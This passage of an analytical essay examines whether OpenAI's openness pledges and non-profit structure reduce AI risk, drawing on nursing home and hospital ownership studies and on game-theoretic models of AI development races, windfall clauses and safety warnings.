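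A lab can try to change its policy, but it cannot recall what it has released. Krakovna thought it would be "extremely unsafe" to release all the code needed to run an AGI before extensive testing. Anyone with enough computing power could run the code, and it would be hard to shut the program down or stop it from copying itself across the internet. If a company finds a flaw in a system that only it can run, it can repair the system or switch it off, but once thousands of people have copies, it can only publish a correction and hope they install it.

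The founders' plan therefore has two weaknesses. Rivals cannot rely on OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI can withdraw it. OpenAI also cannot undo a release that turns out to be a mistake, because others will have kept copies.

### Secrecy, power and leaks

Defenders of openness reply that secrecy is also dangerous. Bill Hibbard, who had started a petition for AI transparency, answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard (2016) wanted public opinion to be overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects. If AI gives its owner great power, the public has reason to worry about a project it cannot see, even when careful people run it.

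Alexander had tried to answer this in advance. He wrote that Microsoft once seemed likely to take over the internet, but Apple and Google then overtook it. He added that governments break up companies that grow too powerful, and that even a world ruled by Google would be less bad than human extinction. But a government can only break up a company in time if it knows what the company has and if AI progresses slowly, and Alexander's main worry was that AI would progress quickly. His ranking of the two disasters also needs their probabilities. If secrecy made tyranny very likely and openness raised the risk of extinction only slightly, the choice would be much harder than he suggested.

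Bostrom accepts that close competition makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. But he describes a case in which openness could help a small group seize control, using a model he admits is unrealistically simple. In this model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years finds a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a team of *n* people, *rny* replaces *ry*.

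If *ry* is 0.5, a lone researcher has a 39% chance of finding any given idea. If success takes ten ideas and everyone works in secret, the lone researcher has about a one in 11,000 chance of finding them all, while a team of ten has a 93% chance. But if nine of the ten ideas are public, the lone researcher needs only the last one, and the chance of success rises to 39%. Openness therefore gives tiny groups a chance to finish first, whereas secrecy favours large organisations. If hardware is scarcer than ideas, openness shifts influence towards those who can buy the most computing power, including governments. Bostrom thought it unclear which would be scarcer. OpenAI's figures on the cost of its models suggest that hardware is. In that case a lone researcher is unlikely to finish first, but publishing ideas also does little to give ordinary people an equal share of power.

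The defenders also argue that secrets don't last. Bostrom observed that the leading companies of the time regularly published their work, partly because good researchers want to build a reputation, and that employees and interns take ideas with them when they change jobs. If a rival will learn of a discovery anyway, a lab that hides it loses the benefits of openness and gains little. Alexander noted that the Soviet Union stole the design of the atomic bomb, but he concluded that the brief American monopoly had done less harm than people might have feared.

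This is a good argument for publishing early research, and Bostrom accepts it for that purpose. It is weaker for the last stage, because even imperfect secrecy can delay rivals. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its inventor explains it freely. If secrecy keeps rivals from using a result for six months, the lab gains enough time for the control work in his example.

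## The case that non-profit status does not make a lab behave safely

OpenAI's founders expected a lab without shareholders to be more patient. Critics reply that shareholders are only one of the things that make a lab hurry, and that a board without shareholders has almost nobody watching it. AI labs are too few and too new to show who is right, but non-profits and companies have both run hospitals and nursing homes for decades, and researchers have compared them many times.

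### Reasons to hurry that do not involve profit

OpenAI had no investors in its first years, but its founders were still in a hurry. In a 2015 email, Altman said he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. A charity can have that reason to move fast as strongly as any company.

This motive can lead even people who care only about safety to cut safety work. Suppose a lab's directors think their own system would carry a 5% risk of disaster and their rival's a 20% risk, and that either lab is equally likely to finish first. As they see it, the overall risk is 12.5%. Skipping some tests would raise the risk from their own system to 8%, but would also raise their chance of winning to 80%. The overall risk would fall to 10.4%, so the directors skip the tests. But the rival's directors may also believe that their own system is the safer one. If they skip tests too, neither lab gains a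 lead and both systems are more dangerous.

An investor can have a weaker motive to race than a non-profit director or founder who thinks the wrong winner would ruin the world and has no way to spread that risk. An investor who owns shares in two rival labs does well whichever of them wins, and one who owns shares in a single lab can lose no more than the shares are worth.

The directors' reasoning is sound if their estimates are right, but they are judging their own lab. OpenAI's founders struggled to judge even one another. In September 2017, during an argument over who should run the lab and whether it should become a for-profit, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever questioned the motives of both Altman and Musk in an email. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the email, in which they asked Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and warned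 Musk against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had been worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would create an AGI dictatorship. If colleagues who worked together every week could not agree on whom to trust, their estimates of a rival lab's values were probably unreliable.

Non-profit labs also care about their reputation. In 2016, according to Transformer, Musk disliked the proposed terms of a partnership with Microsoft so much that he thought it worth "way more than $50M" for OpenAI not to look like a marketing tool. A charity can't offer recruits shares, so it depends heavily on a reputation for important work, and the easiest way to get that reputation is to be first.

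A mission also helps a lab recruit, which may make it faster. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, the law professors Hwang and Lund (2025) write that OpenAI's lofty mission drew top staff away from better-paid jobs at Google and Facebook. They cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms that linked a clear and authentic purpose to better financial results, and other research in which people with a purpose worked harder and accepted lower pay. They offer this in defence of non-profits. In a race, though, staff who work harder for less money help a lab move faster, and they make it more careful only if they think the mission requires care.

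Starting a lab also adds a competitor, even if its founders mean well. This was the complaint in the essay that accused OpenAI of making DeepMind more dangerous. People who distrusted Google had started OpenAI, and in 2021 OpenAI employees who distrusted it on safety left and started another frontier lab, Anthropic. Both groups could have defended their choice with the calculation above.

The harm an extra lab does depends on who would have entered the field anyway. Once there is a second lab, the leader can no longer take its time, but a sixth lab changes much less. A careful lab may also hire people who would otherwise have worked for a careless one. The objection is therefore stronger against OpenAI in 2015, when DeepMind was well ahead, than against a charity that joined the field today.

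### A board that has no owners to answer to

Shareholders can vote directors out, sue them on the company's behalf and inspect its records. They have a reason to do so because a manager's extravagance reduces their returns. Nobody in a non-profit has the same personal interest in limiting what economists call "agency costs", the losses an organisation suffers when its managers serve themselves. Its directors owe legal duties, but Hwang and Lund note that few people have an incentive to enforce them. State attorneys general usually lack the resources and motivation to watch charities closely, and donors are often too inattentive.

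A donor influences a non-profit mainly through the prospect of further gifts, which matters less once the organisation can raise far more elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder at the time, sat on OpenAI's board. One of Musk's associates reported in an email that the idea of becoming a for-profit had "irked" Karnofsky, and that he might give more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. OpenAI still created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Going to court is also difficult for donors. Musk, who had donated to OpenAI, lost his lawsuit in 2026.

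When a state does step in, it may not serve the charity's purpose. The Hershey Trust controls the Hershey chocolate company and manages the endowment of a school for children from poor families. When the trust tried to sell its Hershey shares, the state blocked the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, whose study Hwang and Lund cite, argued that this preserved the company's agency costs, kept the trust from diversifying its investments and made society worse off.

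Shareholders would not fill this gap for AI safety, because they too lose little when a company harms strangers. Without shareholders, a board loses mostly the pressure to be competent. A board that nobody checks can become lax or badly informed, or act on private quarrels. Hwang and Lund attribute the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 more to personal rifts than to defence of the mission.

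Hwang and Lund nevertheless think that a purpose can do much of what owners do. It gives managers a goal, motivates staff, and gives everyone involved a standard for judging the people in charge. For this to work, the purpose has to be authentic, which an organisation can show by giving up profit for it, and they advise founders to make it specific. Civica, a non-profit that makes generic drugs, exists to supply affordable medicines, and its staff can easily tell whether it is doing so. OpenAI's staff have a much harder time telling whether a particular release benefits humanity. They can hold managers to the mission only if they roughly agree on what it requires, but one researcher may think it requires a delay while another thinks people are waiting for a useful tool.

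### Hansmann's theory of trust

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the best-known reason to expect non-profits to behave better. He began with services that buyers cannot judge well, such as hospital care. A patient in an emergency cannot shop around, and may never learn whether the treatment was good enough. A hospital with owners can therefore spend less on care and pay them the savings. Hansmann called this "contract failure", because buyers cannot write or enforce a contract for the quality they want. A non-profit is not allowed to distribute its surplus, so its managers gain less by cheating, and patients have some reason to trust it.

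Customers also have trouble judging a lab's safety testing. A customer can find out in minutes whether a chatbot writes good code, but not whether the lab spent six days or six months looking for dangerous abilities. Skipping this testing saves time and money immediately, while any harm comes later and may be hard to trace.

In Hansmann's theory, managers cheat less when they cannot keep the savings, and buyers notice this and prefer non-profits. Only the claim about managers matters much for AI safety, because a dangerous model can harm people who never bought anything from the lab.

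*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, rejects both claims. It argues that it is a mistake to compare a non-profit manager's gain from cheating with a company manager's, because each manager weighs only their own options. Poor work saves effort as well as money, so a manager on a fixed salary who cannot pocket the savings can still enjoy the leisure. Both kinds of manager will therefore cheat when nobody can tell. AI researchers often work very long hours, but those who enjoy building models and find testing them tedious gain in the same way from skipping the tests.

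The article's theoretical argument implies that non-profits and companies should provide much the same quality when buyers cannot judge it. Nursing homes are a good test of this, because many residents are too ill to assess their care or complain about it.

### Nursing homes

Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, searched 18 databases and found 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003, most of them from the United States. To avoid bias, they blacked out each study's results before deciding whether to include it. In 40 studies, every statistically significant difference favoured the non-profits, and in three, every significant difference favoured the for-profits. The rest were mixed or found no significant difference.

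They then pooled the four most common measures of quality. Non-profit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff. Counting hours alone, this came to about 25 extra minutes of staff time per resident per day. Residents of non-profit homes also had fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying in one position for too long. The odds of having one were 9% lower, but because ulcers are uncommon, this meant only about six fewer for every 1,000 residents. Non-profit homes also used physical restraints slightly less, and government inspectors found slightly fewer violations in them, but chance could explain both differences.

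Results varied widely around these averages. The studies differed on staffing far more than chance would produce, and none of the explanations Comondore and colleagues listed beforehand, such as the date or the country, accounted for it. Nobody has randomly assigned nursing homes to different kinds of owner, or is likely to. Non-profits may attract healthier residents or be located in richer neighbourhoods, and studies can adjust only for the differences they measure.

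More recent work mostly agrees with theirs. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, a 2016 paper on when such evidence is strong enough to justify changing policy, cites three systematic reviews that found worse care in for-profit homes. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official inspections of all 10,168 German homes. For-profits did worse in five of six quality categories but charged about 10% less, so some families may have been getting what they paid for. The Australian study *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* found that death rates in cities were 13% higher in for-profit homes than in non-profit ones, and 17% higher in nearby regional areas. It found no significant difference in emergency visits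 or unplanned hospital stays, which is puzzling if worse care caused the extra deaths.

Sweden is an exception. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* reports no significant difference between non-profit and for-profit homes in resources such as staffing or in how they carried out care. The public sector still owns most of the buildings that private operators use there, which leaves the operators fewer decisions to make. If that explains the result, public rules can make the owner's legal form matter less.

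Non-profit nursing homes probably give somewhat better care on average, which supports Hansmann against his recent critic. But the advantage is modest, and it varies so much that a particular home's legal form is a poor predictor of the quality of its care.

### Hospitals and dialysis clinics

The gap is smaller in hospitals. In 2002, P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled 14 American studies that had adjusted for differences between patients. Adults in private for-profit hospitals were 2% more likely to die than those in private non-profit ones, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 3.8%. If 50 of every 1,000 patients die in a non-profit hospital, about 51 would die in a for-profit one. *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports this result and a single study of 1.6 million patients around the time of birth, in which the risk of death was 9.5% higher in for-profit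 hospitals. It also reports that payments for care were 19% higher at for-profits, so patients were not trading worse care for a lower price.

Such small differences can disappear when researchers use newer data or adjust for more factors. Devereaux's team also pooled eight studies of dialysis clinics and found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profits. But *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities*, which covers patients from 1998 to 2003, reports similar risks at both. In *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, non-profit patients had 5% fewer hospital admissions before any adjustment. The gap shrank to 2% after adjusting for age, race, sex, years on dialysis, region and how long the clinic had had the same owner, and disappeared after also adjusting for the care patients had received before dialysis. That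 last step also excluded patients with missing records, about 30% of the total, which makes its result less conclusive.

The newer hospital studies have mixed results. In *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a slightly smaller share of heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals than at non-profits (6.26% against 6.53%), but a larger share had to return within 30 days. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals considered their staffing levels unsafe, compared with 54% at non-profits. The non-profits did clearly better, but more than half of their nurses still considered staffing unsafe.

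Average quality is also weak evidence of how managers respond when they are offered money to change course. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied how hospitals responded to a change in financing meant to improve care for the poor. Because the hospitals had not chosen the change, their responses are better evidence of what their managers wanted than an ordinary comparison would be. Managers of private non-profits were "just as responsive to financial incentives" as those of for-profits, and Duggan concluded that they were "no more altruistic". Government hospitals responded differently because their owner adjusts its support when their income changes, which economists call a soft budget constraint. The extra public money did not improve the health of the poor.

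Duggan's result is consistent with non-profits having a small advantage in average quality. A non-profit may start with slightly better habits and still pursue a large new source of income as eagerly as a company would. Duggan's finding about the response to new money matters more for a lab whose potential revenue has grown from nothing to billions of dollars.

*Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) studied government and non-profit hospitals that became for-profit. Deaths in hospital did not change, but complications from pneumonia increased. So the type of ownership had some effect, though not on the most serious outcome.

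Competitors influence non-profits too. The economists Kessler and McClellan found that American areas with for-profit hospitals spent about 2.4% less on hospital care, with virtually the same results for patients. They attributed this to for-profits making other hospitals more efficient. In *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (2007), Horwitz and Nichols found that the services a non-profit hospital offers vary with the share of for-profits in its market. In hospitals this influence may do no harm and can even save money. A non-profit AI lab competing with companies would face the same kind of influence, and those companies might be setting the pace of releases.

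### Companies that foundations control

OpenAI no longer looks much like a non-profit hospital, because since October 2025 it has been a company controlled by a foundation. This form is common in northern Europe. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, controls the Danish brewer and spends the dividends on scientific research. Hwang and Lund cite figures showing that Denmark has roughly 1,400 such foundations, which account for 5% to 10% of its economic activity, about half of its research and development, and over 70% of the value of its stock market.

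Steen Thomsen and Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as investor-owned ones. In theory they should do badly, because the foundation's board picks its own successors and no one on it gets rich if the company thrives. In later work on Danish firms, they suggested that this is because large bonuses for some tasks lead managers to neglect others that are harder to measure. In an AI lab, prevented accidents are harder to measure than revenue or release dates, so a foundation that gives managers smaller bonuses for hitting targets might get more safety work from them.

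The Danish research is good evidence that a company can survive for a long time without investors in charge, and so that a board without owners need not become incompetent. But it is weak evidence about safety, because it measured the firms' business performance and not the harm they did to outsiders. Foundation-owned firms that earn as much as their rivals may be both careful and profitable, or they may simply behave like their rivals.

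A non-profit foundation can also have a financial interest in releasing models. The OpenAI Foundation's charitable spending depends largely on the value of its shares in the company. Its directors may gain nothing personally from a successful release, but the Foundation would have more to spend on health care or other good causes. A board that takes those causes seriously could find it harder to delay a profitable model.

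### How far the comparison with AI holds

Poor care in a nursing home harms the home's own residents, whose families can at least try to move them, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never dealt with the lab. This strengthens the case for a charity in one way, because a company loses even less by harming strangers than by harming customers, while OpenAI's stated purpose covers everyone. But strangers can't take their business elsewhere, so a careless charity would get less warning that something was wrong.

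The size of the harm matters more. Researchers can detect a 2% difference in hospital deaths because hospitals treat millions of patients. An AI lab might operate for years without a serious accident and then cause an enormous one, and no study of nursing homes can show which legal form makes that less likely. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and non-profit status reduces that chance by about 8%, the same proportion by which it reduces pressure ulcers. The chance would still be over 9%, so the reduction would be valuable but wouldn't make the lab safe.

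Nursing homes are also under little pressure to be first. Their main temptation is to save money on staff, and staffing is where non-profit homes do best. A frontier lab can spend heavily on staff, including safety researchers, and still release a model before those researchers have finished their work. Better staffing at non-profit nursing homes is therefore weak evidence that a non-profit lab would not rush a release.

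Hansmann's mechanism has another problem at OpenAI, because it depends on people being unable to keep the money they save by cutting corners. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which let it give employees a financial stake in its growth, and staff now hold shares in the company. The Foundation still cannot distribute profits to insiders, but this ban does not cover the employees who build the models, test them and report the results to the board.

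## What mathematical models of AI races say about rivalry and shared information

A promise to share may make the race to build advanced AI less intense, while open research may add competitors and narrow the gaps between them. Mathematical models help compare these two effects because a modeller can change one factor at a time and calculate how the risk of disaster changes.

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published two years before OpenAI's launch. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with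 probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0.5, a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 1, skipping all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to the gap between the most and least capable teams possible. If *µ* is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

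Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

### Three states of knowledge

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

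- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains *ε* × *es*/*µ*.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. This costs the team *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/*µ* = 1/*n* and *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* is at least *en*. The risk rises with more rivals or more enmity, and falls when skill matters more.

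In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the fewest safety precautions, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

In the third case, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, *e* is 0.5, and the leader's safety is *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety at least 0.2 below the leader's, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − 0.2 to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth 0.5*s*. Overtaking is better for the runner-up if *s* is above 0.4, so the leader sets its safety at 0.4. In general, the leader chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

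| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) |

Safety cannot go above 1. The second risk formula holds while *µ* is no more than *en* − *e* + 1, and the last term of the third drops out if *µ* is less than *e*. With *µ* set to 1, the formulas give these risks:

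| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

### What non-profit pledges and openness change

A credible promise to share the benefits of AI lowers enmity (*e*), because a rival loses less if the lab that made the promise wins. With two teams and public knowledge, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 0.67 to 0.42. But if the number of teams also rises from two to five, the risk returns to 0.67, because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability.

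OpenAI added another lab to the race. In the model, with public knowledge and enmity of 1, going from two labs to three raises the risk from 0.67 to 0.75. Even a lab founded to make the race safer would have to lower everyone's enmity to about 0.75 to bring the risk back to 0.67.

The effect of a promise to share also depends on who makes it. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in the example of the runner-up, only the runner-up's enmity affected the leader's choice. A leader that promises to share can be more careful, because the runner-up has less reason to overtake it. The same promise from the runner-up doesn't make the leader any more careful. In 2015 OpenAI was well behind DeepMind, and its founders dreaded a DeepMind victory, so by this model their promise did little for safety at that time. It would have helped more later, when OpenAI was ahead.

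Openness about methods and code can let more teams enter the race, which raises *n*. It can also narrow the gap between weak and strong teams, which lowers *µ* and matches Bostrom's argument that openness shrinks a leader's lead. Openness may lower *e* as well, since Armstrong and his co-authors list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. When every team knows all teams' capabilities, the risk depends on *µ* and *e* only through the ratio *µ*/*e*, so if openness halves both, the risk doesn't change.

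Finally, openness about capabilities changes what the teams know. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Since a lab can't unlearn its own capability, the practical choice is between private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, and public knowledge, where each team knows everyone's. Which is safer depends on the model's other parameters. With two teams, *µ* of 1 and enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer (a risk of 0.42 against 0.56). With *µ* of 2 and enmity of 1, it is more dangerous (0.42 against 0.33).

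Promises to share profits also reduce risk more when capabilities are public. With two teams and a *µ* of 1, the risk falls towards zero as enmity does if both teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, the risk never drops below a third, because weak teams still cut corners in case their rival is weak too. So a lab that promises to share its profits but hides its progress may lose much of the promise's safety benefit.

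### When public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a degree of luck. They study two states racing for a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

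e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant, not enmity. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

Public knowledge now leads rivals to compete less and take more care if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn that they are close. Close rivals have a strong reason to cut corners in a decisive race, because a small cut in safety can settle who wins. They have less reason to do so in a less decisive race, where such a cut improves their chances little. With *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. Even then the added risk can be small. Where the slightest lead always wins, the formulas in the table above give a risk of about 0.49 whether knowledge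 is public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the route to a bomb was much clearer, and the American government was spending heavily and in secret. This pattern supports the plan of sharing openly at first and restricting later, at least for information about capabilities, but it is still difficult to notice when the race has changed.

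Emery-Xu and his co-authors also warn that unproven boasts can speed up a race. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. Under the model, the United States might have raced less if the Soviet Union had really been far ahead and proved it. An AI lab that hints at a powerful unreleased model, without letting anyone check, could have the same effect on its rivals as Khrushchev's boast. But Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose the missile race as an illustration because it fits their model, so it doesn't test the model.

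In their basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can cause one too, each side has less to gain from its own precautions, and both take fewer. This version is probably closer to the real situation, since several labs now train and release powerful models at the same time. They also model players who mind a disaster to different degrees, such as democracies and autocracies. A player that minds more takes more care, but it takes less against a careless rival than against a careful one. If a non-profit board minds disasters more than a company's board does, competition would make it somewhat less cautious.

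### Sharing profits and sharing knowledge as bargains

One way to lower enmity is a windfall clause, in which labs agree in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors. The winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. The labs may not care for the causes that receive it, and *e*wc measures how much they dislike them, on the same scale as enmity. The clause then acts as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

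*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τe*wc).

Suppose two labs have an enmity of 1, *µ* is 1, and each knows both labs' capabilities. If both pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as winning (*e*wc = 0), effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk falls from 0.67 to 0.42. If *e*wc is 0.4, effective enmity is 0.63 and the risk is 0.49. If they consider the causes as bad as a disaster, the pledge has no effect. So it matters who chooses the causes, and a foundation controlled by one lab may not reassure the others much.

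OpenAI's old profit cap resembled a windfall clause that only one lab had signed. After the 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, which is roughly like pledging 26% of the profits. With *e*wc at 0.4, the risk would fall only from 0.67 to 0.60 even if both labs made that pledge. A pledge has to cover most of the prize before it changes the race much. At 90%, the risk would be about 0.15.

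Bova and colleagues find that labs gain from signing the clause in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that it should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no lab makes a sacrifice alone. Getting the winner to pay is a harder problem, and they acknowledge that a lab with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it. This is a serious weakness, because the pledge calms rivals only if they expect the winner to keep it.

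*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a long race between two states in which the leader shares knowledge in exchange for the laggard stopping its own research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

If the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable, a deal in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard stays out of the race works only for certain gaps between them. In one worked example, both sides cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery, the laggard would rather try to win. At three or more, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this a Goldilocks effect. They also show why sharing knowledge can work when paying the laggard to stay out doesn't. With payments alone,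 the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay, and the laggard, expecting this, refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race.

Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons programmes and received help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine countries have built nuclear weapons, though about 40 could. However, some studies they cite found that civilian help made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

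This argument supports selective sharing more strongly than open publication. The leader in the model shares selected discoveries with one rival, on the condition that the rival stops racing. A lab that publishes everything loses that bargaining power, because its rivals can read the papers and keep racing. OpenAI's Charter has a different weakness. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safe project that is about to succeed and to assist it, but doesn't say what OpenAI would get in return.

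Labs that are level with each other also benefit from being able to observe their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster is possible whenever the most advanced AI exceeds what that research can handle. If the firms are tied and only a little beyond that threshold, both pause until safety catches up, but if they are far beyond it, both race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their further result that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. In a one-shot model, a lab can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how hard to race, while in a model that runs over time, it may also be able to check whether the rival has kept its side of a pause.

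### Safety warnings that make rivals speed up

A lab can share information about dangers as well as methods. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and set up a project to help defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

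In Ding's model, lab A has proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders who see the warning can reduce the danger. Lab B also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its research. Advanced labs are more likely to make such discoveries, so B can guess how advanced A is, even though the warning doesn't include that information.

Speeding up is worth *v*H to B if A is advanced and a smaller amount, *v*L, if A is not. It costs *c*, plus an extra *h* once B knows that the danger is real. B therefore speeds up only if it thinks that A is advanced with a probability of at least

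*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*L) / (*v*H − *v*L).

Let *q* be the share of labs with such proof that are advanced. A warning can make B speed up only if *q* > *u*, meaning that the news that A is probably ahead outweighs the news that the technology is dangerous. In Ding's example, *v*H is 10, *v*L is 0, and *c* and *h* are both 3, so *u* is 0.6. Since *q* is 0.7, warnings sometimes make B speed up.

Advanced labs have the most to lose if B speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. When A benefits moderately from issuing a warning, 18% of advanced labs with proof publish it, compared with 28% of the others. B speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. If a subsidy raises the benefit enough, more labs publish, B speeds up after every warning, and the risk is higher than with no warnings. Without a subsidy or other outside reward, warnings always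 reduce the risk in this model, because a lab that shares in the harm from an accident, and warns only to prevent one, won't publish if it expects the warning to do more harm than good.

Ding also tests a confidential channel that reaches some of the defenders but not B. When labs can use it alongside public warnings, B speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without it. Private warnings to the right people can therefore be a useful addition to public ones.

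There is little evidence yet on how often real labs react this way. Ding notes that one can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But labs do seem to respond quickly to signs of a rival's progress, since OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

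### Who joins the race and who opens a model

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. If there are too many firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

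This supports the complaint that OpenAI made things worse by adding a competitor. But according to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the entry of a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. Likewise, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a new team usually adds risk because it is as hostile as the rest, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model the newcomer can have different aims.

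OpenAI's founders wanted it to be a newcomer of this kind. Its caution could have this effect only if it were binding and visible to rivals, and OpenAI's early promises were neither. A charity could meet those conditions if its rules prevented it from racing, but OpenAI's rules didn't.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. They can make a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work, but more likely when there are many. Limits on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a market with only a few labs.

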